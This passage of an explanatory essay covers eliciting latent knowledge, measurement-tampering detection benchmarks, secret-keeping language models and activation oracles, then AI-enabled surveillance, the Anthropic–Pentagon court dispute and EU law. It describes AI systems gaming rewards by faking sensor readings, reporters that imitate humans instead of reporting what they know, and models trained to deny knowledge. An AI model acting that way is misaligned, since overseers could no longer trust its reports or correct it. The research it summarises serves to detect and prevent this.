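The experiments do not settle Silver and Sutton's central dispute with Byrnes, because they did not test what happens when a user's feedback corrects the reward over months, or whether a more capable agent would learn to prevent that correction. They do make it hard to argue that a reward is safe just because it comes from a measurement instead of an opinion. A grounded reward protects against a rater's mistaken beliefs, but it creates a new risk when the readings can improve without the outcome improving.

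Developers could reduce that risk by keeping some measurements out of the reward and checking the reward against them, much as Helff and colleagues compared the simple verifier's scores with results on the renamed trains. For example, a doctor could test the user's fitness on a treadmill twice a year. If the wristband score rose while the treadmill results fell, the developers would know that something had gone wrong. But if they then added the treadmill results to the reward, they would need another independent test.

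## How can people find out what a system knows when the cameras do not show it?

A treadmill test can expose a misleading wristband score because it measures something the wristband misses. Sometimes no available instrument would reveal a problem, even though the AI system must have taken the problem into account to predict the readings. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get such a system to report what it knows.

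### The diamond in the vault

In one example, an AI system protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery, and people watch the diamond through a camera. Part of the system is a network called the predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tests many sequences with the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

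Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might lock a door before a burglar reaches it. Another might let the burglar take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If both produce the same video, nothing in the search favors the first. The second sequence is measurement tampering, a way of gaming a measured reward by making sensors show a good result without achieving it.

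The predictor has to take the picture into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the burglary, because otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Its calculations therefore probably contain the information that the diamond is gone, as latent knowledge. Christiano and his co-authors want to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which would use those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer was no, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

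### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can be sure what happened. Training rewards the reporter whenever its answer matches the human answer.

Two very different reporters would get a perfect score. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

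| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The burglar fails | The diamond is there | The diamond is there |
| The burglar takes the diamond in full view | It is gone | It is gone |
| The burglar leaves an obviously fake picture | It is gone | It is gone |
| The burglar leaves a perfect picture | It is gone | The diamond is there |

People cannot include the last case in the training data, because they would not know the right answer. If they sometimes make mistakes in the other cases, the human simulator will even score higher, because it copies their mistakes.

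*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A training method based on feedback cannot be certain to produce an honest AI if it depends only on the AI's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can reward correct answers about rain but not about sunshine. An AI that reports its best guess about the sun and one that reports whatever people would accept can behave identically throughout training.

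The theorem shows that training cannot guarantee the honest version, but training might usually produce it if the network's inductive bias favours it. Nobody knows how often that would happen. The theorem does not cover methods that examine an AI's internal calculations as well as its answers.

### Two proposed fixes

Christiano and his co-authors test ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail.

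One proposal is to get the training answers from somebody who knows about the trick. That person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows that it is gone, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward.

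The breaker replies that the reporter could instead imitate a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. The reporter would then answer every training question correctly but still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to any human, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

Another proposal is to favour the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator only needs something like a dictionary. If the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe and the translator for a small predictor takes 1 million, a penalty on length would favour the translator.

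However, a larger predictor may need a longer dictionary. If it represents the room as individual atoms, the rule for translating atoms into "the diamond is on the pedestal" might take 50 million bits. The human simulator's length depends on how people think, not on how the predictor works, so it would still take only 10 million bits, and the penalty would now favour it even though it is the wrong reporter.

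Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But they could still imagine cases where simulating a person would be quicker. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could get that reward by using the predictor's internal numbers to choose at random among the stories that fit the video.

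In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not contradict him, because penalties on length and computing time depend on more than behaviour. But in ARC's report, the breaker found a way for each proposed fix to fail.

### The first tests of tampering detection

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four datasets for studying this problem experimentally. They contain examples in which the measurements can look good when the outcome is bad.

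In the simplest version, the vault is a list in a short computer program and the diamond is an item in it. Some lines of code are written to steal the diamond, and others to protect it. The program then measures the greatest shine and hardness of anything in the vault and prints the vault's contents. Tampering code might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, or rewrite the shine measurement so that it always gives the value for a diamond.

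The training data contained 5,000 programs without tampering and 20,000 in which tampering was possible. In 8,000 of those 20,000, all three measurements were good and the diamond was there, while in another 2,000 all three were good but the diamond was gone. The researchers knew which programs were in each group but did not give the detection methods this information.

They first trained a network with 350 million weights to predict the measurements. Their best method then looked for signs of tampering in the network's internal numbers. It relied on the idea that failed tampering leaves measurements that disagree. If the hardness is right but the shine is wrong, for example, some code has probably interfered. The method learned to distinguish programs with such disagreements from the 5,000 clean ones, then looked for the same signs in programs whose measurements all agreed.

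This method had an AUC of 0.93, meaning it gave a real diamond a higher score than a fake success 93% of the time. Another, built on the assumption that fakes would look stranger than real successes, scored 0.91. A third, which left certain examples out of part of the training, scored 0.89. When the researchers set a cutoff meant to let 5% of the fakes through, the two best methods let through 3.8% (about 76 of the 2,000 fakes) and 3.5%.

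The other collections were harder.

| Task | Measurements | How they can mislead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an AI in a story will earn a target profit | A bank's website, a call to the bank and a list of transactions | The AI creates a fake bank website | Best method better than simple ones, but far from perfect |
| Judge whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Three features of the edited text | Other conditions trigger similar edits | Two methods better than simple ones |
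| Judge whether a program is correct | Five to ten tests | A wrong program passes every test | No method better than simple ones |

One possible reason for the failures is that the last two tasks contain no strong evidence of failed tampering. A program that fails one test may just have an ordinary bug. The diamond results are also hard to judge, because the paper says in one place that no method came close to a detector trained on the correct answers, and in another that four did.

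People wrote the tampering code or had GPT-4 write the stories about it, so none of these experiments involved an AI that was trying to avoid detection. A system rewarded more for tampering that left no evidence would be a much harder test.

### Reading secrets from language models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, later trained three kinds of language model to keep secrets and then tried to extract the secrets. One gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed instructions written in a code and refused to reveal them. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's sex but denied knowing it.

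The third model learned from 500 questions and answers on subjects such as health. The answers always suited a woman in one version and a man in another. The training data never stated the user's sex, so the model had to infer it, much as a system might infer a fact about its surroundings that no sensor measures directly.

The researchers gave the results of each extraction method to a smaller AI model, which had to guess the secret. It had one guess at the word and five at the coded instruction. It chose between two answers for the user's sex, so it would have been right about half the time by chance.

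Some of the methods relied on the secretive model's internal numbers. For example, the logit lens converts numbers from the middle of a calculation into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder splits the numbers into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, in the hope that people can tell what each one represents. Both methods consistently helped the guesser.

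But Cywiński and colleagues found that simpler methods worked best with all three models. The researchers wrote the beginning of a model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence. This helps outside auditors, who often cannot see a model's internal numbers.

It is less encouraging for the diamond problem. The secretive models had learned to talk about words, instructions and people before anyone trained them to withhold information. A video predictor may never have connected its information about the diamond with any sentence, so it may have nothing to reveal in words. A human simulator that finished the sentence would still report what a person would believe.

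*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and Chua, 2025) comes closer to the reporter that ARC imagined. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's internal numbers, called activations, and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, the oracle examined a model playing a guessing game and identified the model's goal and secret word, "tree". It could do this even though its training included no activations from models that had been modified to hold new information.

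An oracle can also give a correct answer without finding what the model knows. Activations contain traces of the text a model has just read, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct that text and answer from it. For instance, if a burglar's conversation in the text mentioned a fake picture, the oracle could guess that the diamond was gone, as any reader could. The paper also lists invented answers, vague answers and the lack of a way to verify answers as problems with current oracles.

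A negative answer also does not show that a model has no secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for tampering would report nothing unusual even if the model's activations contained evidence of tampering.

Natural language autoencoders, a method Anthropic published in 2026, offer a partial check. One network describes the system's activations in words, and another tries to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, the description contains much of the information. But the words may not mean what a reader takes them to mean, because the two networks could use an ordinary word in an unusual way.

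In the guessing games, researchers planted the secret, so they could check whether a method had found it. If a system had learned something from sensor data that humans did not know, they would have no correct answers to check the method against.

### When the concepts are unfamiliar

Sometimes people can see a system's data but can't interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone with a camera and LiDAR, an instrument that measures distances with laser light. The drone sends both feeds to a person, who sees the LiDAR data as a meaningless cloud of points, but the drone's AI can use the same points to estimate the size and shape of nearby objects.

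Translation may be easy in such cases. Suppose a predictor stores what is at every point (*x*, *y*, *z*), while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in the burglar's bag or abroad. A short program could find the diamond's coordinates and check which of those places contains them. Translation is much harder if the predictor divides up the world in a way that has no counterpart in human thought.

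In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Schut and colleagues used the chess program AlphaZero to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that were stronger along the moves it rated best than along worse moves it had evaluated. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from example positions and that human games did not already explain well.

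Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. This is good evidence that people can be taught at least some of what AlphaZero had learned, but four players are too few to show how much others would gain. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice with that kind of position.

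Chess makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. Both the player and the program see the whole board, the rules are exact, and a strong program can check a suggested move in seconds. Grandmasters also have years of experience and a large vocabulary for describing positions. With sensor data, much of the situation is invisible, and it can take years to find out whether a prediction was right. Similar teaching can still work outside games. Ophthalmologists, for example, learned to recognize signs of a patient's sex in the retina.

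Building a system that can teach people what it knows also takes more work than building one that only predicts. Christiano and his co-authors compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could be much more expensive to train. Developers in a hurry might settle for accurate predictions, and the gap between what the systems know and what people know would then grow.

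The chess study also did not need to test honesty, because AlphaZero played to win and the researchers could judge its moves without asking it about them. If they had used a reporter that described AlphaZero's ideas in words, they would have had to check whether the descriptions were accurate or just sounded convincing to grandmasters.

### Are ordinary checks enough?

One could reasonably object that a perfect picture in front of a camera is an artificial problem, because the owners could weigh the pedestal, install a second camera, ask an independently trained AI or open the vault the next morning. Scientists often settle questions about hidden things by getting a better instrument. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its predicted position.

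Roger and colleagues partly agree. They think that measuring short-term results in several ways and detecting tampering would be enough to supervise AI in many jobs. In their example, an AI at a power plant might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters, but both are concrete events that people can define and measure. The approach works less well if results take much longer than a week to appear, or if people cannot tell good work from bad until the project is finished, as may happen in research.

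Extra sensors are most useful against accidents. If five sensors each independently miss one theft in ten, all five would miss only one theft in 100,000. But a planning system might consider ten million ways of operating the vault that end with the diamond gone, and all five sensors would miss about 100 of them. If the system chooses plans by their predicted readings, those 100 would look as good as plans that protected the diamond. Adding sensors would reduce the number of such plans, but a larger search would increase it.

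Christiano and colleagues also object to relying on people to keep installing sensors faster than an AI can find ways round them. They study the worst case because a method that works on AI systems of human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to invent another. That is a good reason for some researchers to look for a general solution, but it does not show that the worst case is likely. Nobody has yet shown that a real video predictor contains clear knowledge of tampering that its reporter's answers leave out.

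Other checks have similar limits. Comparing several independently trained models would help if they made different mistakes, but if people train all their reporters on the same human answers, all of them might become human simulators. Waiting for later outcomes works if the fake picture eventually falls down and the owners can recover the diamond, but it does not protect against harm they cannot undo.

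One practical test is to hide some sensors from the system. The forum post *some hacky elk ideas* suggests that this would work best with a whole type of data that the system ignores, provided that faking the other readings would not also fake the hidden ones. If the vault had a hidden scale, for example, its owners could ask the reporter about the diamond and compare its answers with the weight. A reporter that kept saying the diamond was there when the scale read zero would be unreliable. But passing the test would be good evidence only that the reporter was honest about tricks the scale could expose.

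## What can AI learn about people from ordinary sensors, and who gains power from it?

Extra sensors can reveal that an AI system has faked a result, but they also record everyone who walks past. Doctors have used AI to find unexpected signs of illness in X-rays and heart traces. Governments, companies and strangers could use similar methods to learn private facts about people who never agreed to be examined. Most of these facts concern specific people and events, such as who was in a café on Tuesday, and they can give one group power over another.

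### Recognizing people by how they disturb Wi-Fi

A modern Wi-Fi router can aim its signal at a particular phone or laptop because that device regularly sends back a short report on how the signal is arriving. Anyone walking nearby absorbs and reflects some of the radio waves, which changes the reports, and each person changes them slightly differently.

In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) tested whether a neural network could recognize people from these reports. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, they recorded 197 volunteers walking along a set path past devices in four fixed positions. Technical faults left usable reports for 161 of them, with about 40 normal walks each. They trained the network on 80% of the walks, and it correctly identified the walker in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% for random guessing.

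The network still recognized people reliably when they walked fast or carried a crate, although it had trained only on normal walks. A device in the next room worked almost as well as the others. The researchers also gave the network recordings of the empty room from just before or after a volunteer's walks. It rarely matched these to the right volunteer, so it had not simply learned to recognize the recording session.

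However, these were laboratory conditions. The researchers asked volunteers not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, and each person took part for an hour at most. The network may have learned partly from their shoes or clothes, so nobody knows whether it would recognize them a month later. Its accuracy also depended heavily on where the devices were. When it was trained on reports from one position and tested on reports from another, its accuracy was usually below 5%, and a little above 25% for the best pair of positions.

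The most important limit for surveillance is that the network always had to choose one of the 161 volunteers, so it would have identified a stranger as one of them. Todt and colleagues could not measure how well it would handle people it had never seen, which anyone searching a whole city would need to know.

They still consider the threat serious, because people who avoid cameras or leave their phones at home may not think about Wi-Fi. In their example, an oppressive state uses a café's network to record people on their way to a protest, then recognizes them when they pass the café again. Sending the reports less often would barely reduce accuracy. Encrypting them might help, but would require changing the Wi-Fi standard. KIT's *Press Release 069/2025* (2025) calls for privacy safeguards in IEEE 802.11bf, a standard for using Wi-Fi as a sensor.

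### Working out where someone took a photograph

A photograph may reveal its location through buildings, plants, road markings and signs, even if the person who posted it did not say where they were. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on street scenes, and the best ones placed up to 49% of the scenes within one kilometre of the correct location.

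Locating a photo to within one kilometre can reveal a neighbourhood but not a home. In a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, about 31,000 people live within one kilometre of any point, but only about 300 live within 100 metres. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested whether models could locate 1,080 street scenes from South Korea to within 100 metres. Using only the image, the best model, a version of Google's Gemini, succeeded for 3.52% of them.

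Captions mattered much more than the choice of model. When captions gave explicit clues to the location, the best models placed more than 45% of scenes within one kilometre of their true location, and one small model's success rate at that distance rose from 3.06% to 21.85%. The practical danger therefore depends largely on what people write beside their pictures. Someone who collected several pictures from one account could probably narrow down the location further, though the tests did not measure this. Newer models may also do better than those tested in 2025.

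*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of harm. A picture of a recognizable person outside a clinic reveals where that person was at one moment. A picture of an empty back garden can reveal where a family lives, and that information may stay useful for years.

### Reading health and emotions

Wearable devices can detect some illnesses in everyday life, not just in a sleep clinic. In the Apple Heart Study, which Marco Perez and colleagues published in 2019, 419,297 people wore a watch that measured their pulse with light. The software notified them if their pulse was repeatedly irregular, which can be a sign of atrial fibrillation. Only 2,161 people, or 0.52%, received a notification.

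The researchers sent these people a patch that records the heart's electrical activity, and 450 returned one with usable data. Of those patches, 34% showed atrial fibrillation. This figure probably understates the watch's accuracy, because the condition comes and goes and people typically put on the patch about two weeks after the notification. When the watch sent another notification while someone was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. The researchers could not tell how many cases the watch missed.

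These participants had volunteered and received their own results. An employer or insurer with access to the same readings could also learn about the illness, perhaps before the wearer did.

Emotions are much harder to infer, because no patch can confirm that somebody is angry. Developers often train their systems on actors' expressions or on other people's opinions of a face. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to emotion. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

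Suppose an office worker is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 30% of that time. She also scowls during 10% of the rest of the day because she is concentrating. Even if a camera detected every scowl perfectly and reported each one as anger, about 86% of its reports would be wrong, and a manager might still believe them.

### Following someone from camera to camera

Many cameras are too far away to show a face clearly, so researchers train networks to match people by their clothes, build and posture. A common test collection, Market-1501, has images of 1,501 people from six cameras outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The network gets a picture of someone from one camera and has to find the same person in pictures from the others.

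In 2018 Weijian Deng and colleagues reported that a network trained on images from these cameras ranked a correct picture first 75.8% of the time. When they trained it on images from a different university's cameras, the figure was 43.1%. Later systems have scored above 95% after training on the Tsinghua images, and have narrowed the gap for unfamiliar cameras. But the clothes that help a network follow someone across a campus may be no help the next day, when the person is wearing something else.

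Cars are easier to follow because each has a number plate. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing with a brief by two US civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites an Associated Press investigation into this kind of tracking. The investigation found that the US Border Patrol was monitoring drivers across the country and detaining people whose travel patterns it considered suspicious. A system can link a car's journeys correctly and still be wrong about why the driver made them.

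### One search, ten thousand innocent people

Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when a system searches a large population. Suppose the police want to find 100 people in a city of 10 million and scan everyone once. The system recognizes 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else to somebody on the list. It flags

100 × 0.9 = 90 wanted people and 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 innocent people.

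Only 90 of the 10,090 people the system flags are wanted (0.9%), even though it correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people.

A second sensor can greatly change this result. Suppose the police add a system that recognizes people by their walk and has the same error rates. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Rule for flagging someone | Wanted people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are wanted |
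|---|---|---|---|
| Face matches | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Face and walk both match, with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Face and walk both match, but 20% of false face matches also have a false walk match | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Either one matches, with independent errors | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Requiring two matches works very well if the errors are independent, because only 0.1% of the 10,000 innocent people would also match on the second test. But the errors may have a common cause. A wanted man's brother might resemble him in both face and walk. If the police have put the wrong person's records in the database, every sensor could correctly recognize that person and the match would still be a mistake.

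If the 0.1% applied to each comparison with one of the 100 people on the list, an innocent person would have 100 chances of a false match. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and the system would flag about 950,000 innocent people.

If everyone passed a camera daily and each day's errors were independent, the system would flag about 31% of innocent people at least once a year. If the errors came from lasting resemblances, it would flag the same 10,000 people every day, which would affect far fewer people but be much worse for those it flagged.

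Some real systems have far lower error rates. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. At that rate, scanning 10 million people would produce about 30 false alerts instead of 10,000. The force's early trials were much less accurate. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex examined them in 2019 and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. However, the newer figure does not count wanted people the cameras missed, and eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black.

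The harm also depends on what police do after an alert. A careful officer can dismiss many false matches in seconds by comparing the two pictures. But the ACLU and CDT brief cites a 2025 Washington Post report that police had ignored their own standards and arrested people after face-recognition matches.

### When watching no longer takes many people

A recording gives its owner little power if nobody has time to examine it. A city with 10,000 cameras produces 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it, with one person per screen, would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, could not watch everyone, even though by 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 180 residents, and a large network of informants.

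Human analysts also limit surveillance because they can refuse orders or tell the public. Edward Snowden, for example, was a contractor for the US National Security Agency when he revealed its mass surveillance programmes in 2013. If software did most of the analysis, fewer people would know about a programme and fewer would have to cooperate.

AI can also combine records that reveal little on their own. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile-phone location data from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that powerful AI could turn scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive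 scale.

A government could use such pictures to stay in power. It could identify the organizers of a protest while the group was still small, then threaten or arrest a dozen people instead of confronting a crowd of 100,000. It could also look for embarrassing facts about judges, journalists and rival politicians. People who suspected this might censor themselves, but Todt and colleagues worry that people might not suspect Wi-Fi sensing at all. They contrast it with the panopticon, an imagined prison whose inmates follow the rules because a guard might be watching. When sensing is hidden, people act as though nobody is watching and so reveal more about themselves.

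There is some evidence that face recognition already helps local governments in China limit protests. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of unrest with local governments' purchases of the technology. Governments bought more after unrest, and weather that normally made protests more likely then had less effect in the places that had bought more. The firms that won the contracts also later developed more software, including for commercial customers. Studying the effect of weather is useful because officials cannot control it, but places that bought more of the technology may also have hired more police or changed in other ways, so the study cannot attribute the whole effect to cameras.

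A company that controlled most of a country's phones or cameras could gain a similar advantage. It could learn which employees were discussing a union, or which customers could not easily switch to a competitor. It could also use the data to improve its products, which would attract more users and produce more data. If the police also came to depend on the company, officials might hesitate to regulate it.

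### What could still limit surveillance

The most practical reason for doubt is that the data are noisy. Wi-Fi recognition fails when the devices move, emotion recognition may be wrong in principle, and a search that flags 10,000 innocent people creates a lot of work for the police. These errors protect people from a government that needs proof before it acts, but much less from one that only wants to frighten them, since a wrongful arrest can frighten the neighbours as much as a correct one. Noise also tends to decrease as developers improve and combine sensors.

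Courts and legislatures can limit even accurate surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's phone-location history from a phone company. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme in which aeroplanes photographed most of the city during the day. People appeared only as dots in the pictures, but the judges reasoned that police could identify them by following the dots and combining the pictures with other records.

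These protections have a large gap. The ACLU and CDT argue that US statutes do not stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They add that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protection for such data narrowly and that enforcement is weak. Their brief supports one side in a lawsuit, but Amodei's statement notes that the intelligence agencies themselves have acknowledged that buying such data raises privacy concerns.

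Citizens have sensors too. The writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread anyway, so the best protection was to let ordinary people watch the powerful. In 2020 Darnella Frazier, a teenager in Minneapolis, filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police had first described his death as a medical incident, and her video became important evidence in the officer's murder trial. AI models that work out where a photograph was taken could also help journalists check where an attack took place.

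Brin's argument is strongest for public events, which a single witness can record. It is weaker for surveillance that depends on linking millions of records, because citizens seldom have access to such records and cannot arrest anyone. Even a bystander's video can lead to punishment only if a court or an employer acts on it. Citizens' use of sensors therefore adds to institutional checks but cannot replace them.

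### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A dispute over whether an AI company may forbid its government to use a model for mass surveillance reached the US courts in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), it began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department wanted to add Anthropic's Claude models to an internal platform. Anthropic's terms ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the department asked for wording that permitted "all lawful uses".

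That wording matters because much of the disagreement is about what the law already allows. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In his view, mass surveillance with AI is legal only where the law has not caught up with the technology. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and Anthropic had already supplied Claude to intelligence agencies.

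The government argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department says the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, had said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If the department meant what Parnell said, Anthropic's clause would have blocked little that it wanted to do, but the two sides could still have disagreed about whether analysing purchased data counts as mass surveillance.

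The talks failed, and President Donald Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Within a day, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance.

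Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the government had used two different laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Date in 2026 | 27 August | 25 September |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won |
| Main reason | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would restrict Claude |

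The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim". The Washington judges were more willing to accept the department's view. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the designation depended on what Anthropic did, not why. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

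The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and ban contractors from using it for Pentagon work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

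Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI to analyse purchased data about millions of Americans. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only the company's right to set terms and criticize the government. Another supplier could offer different terms, or the government could build its own model. A company's contract is also an odd way to protect a whole population's privacy, since the company can change it and voters have no say. A law against the practice would bind every agency and supplier, but Congress has not passed one.

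### What European law bans and allows

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, limits several of these uses, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Companies and governments may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. They also may not use biometric data (measurements of people's bodies or behaviour) to sort individuals by characteristics such as their political opinions or sexual orientation.

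The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work or in schools from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that only detects a scowl is not emotion recognition under the Act unless someone uses it to infer a feeling such as anger. Software that detects a pilot's fatigue is not emotion recognition either, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. A shop may still use emotion recognition on its customers, though other rules apply.

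Police may not use live biometric identification in public places except to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law has to permit it, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each use, although police can begin before getting approval in an emergency. Approval does not make the system more accurate, so false matches remain a problem in all these cases.

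The ban covers live identification but not matching faces in a recording later. The Act classifies later matching as high-risk and requires separate approval for police searches, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. This matters for protests because police can film a crowd and identify people the next day. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Critics said the law violated the AI Act. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June anyway.

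The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it might not fully cover a European version of the Anthropic dispute. Its preamble lists gait as a feature that biometric systems can recognize, so identifying people by Wi-Fi could count as biometric. Locating a photo of an empty street would not, though other privacy laws might apply.

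### Cameras that people wear

Camera glasses let one person do what once required a network of fixed cameras. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's glasses to existing search services and identified some of the strangers they passed, sometimes finding their home addresses too. They published a demonstration to warn people but did not release the software. The demonstration did not measure how often the system would name the wrong person.

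The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its glasses. Meta's 2025 models record video in clips of a few minutes and have a light that shows when the camera is on. This light would be much less useful on glasses that recorded all day, because it would always be on. The wearer might want the recording to find where they left their keys, but it would also include everyone they met.

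Wearable cameras could support Brin's idea of citizens watching the powerful, since a person wearing one would already be recording if a police officer attacked somebody. But if the recordings went to one company's servers, that company could hold more footage than any of its users, and a government could demand or buy access to it.

The AI Act's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover a private person wearing such glasses. Europe's general data-protection law may cover them, because in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that the exemption for purely personal activities did not apply to a home security camera that also filmed the street. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit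 under that law. The law lists fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, hands or face as protected biometric identifiers, but not the way a person walks.

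## Could new knowledge or wide sensing lead to a catastrophe?

Surveillance can ruin lives and keep a bad government in power, but some researchers fear that AI could kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control away from people. They describe two main ways this could happen. Somebody could use dangerous knowledge that an AI system had found or spread, or a system that knew more than its overseers could act against them. Either would require several things to go wrong, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

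### Information that is true and harmful

Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed, like the blueprint of a weapon, or just a general idea that gives a capable person something to try. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to facts that are already public can be hazardous too. There are countless possible ways to do harm, and a hint about where to look can shorten the search for an effective one.

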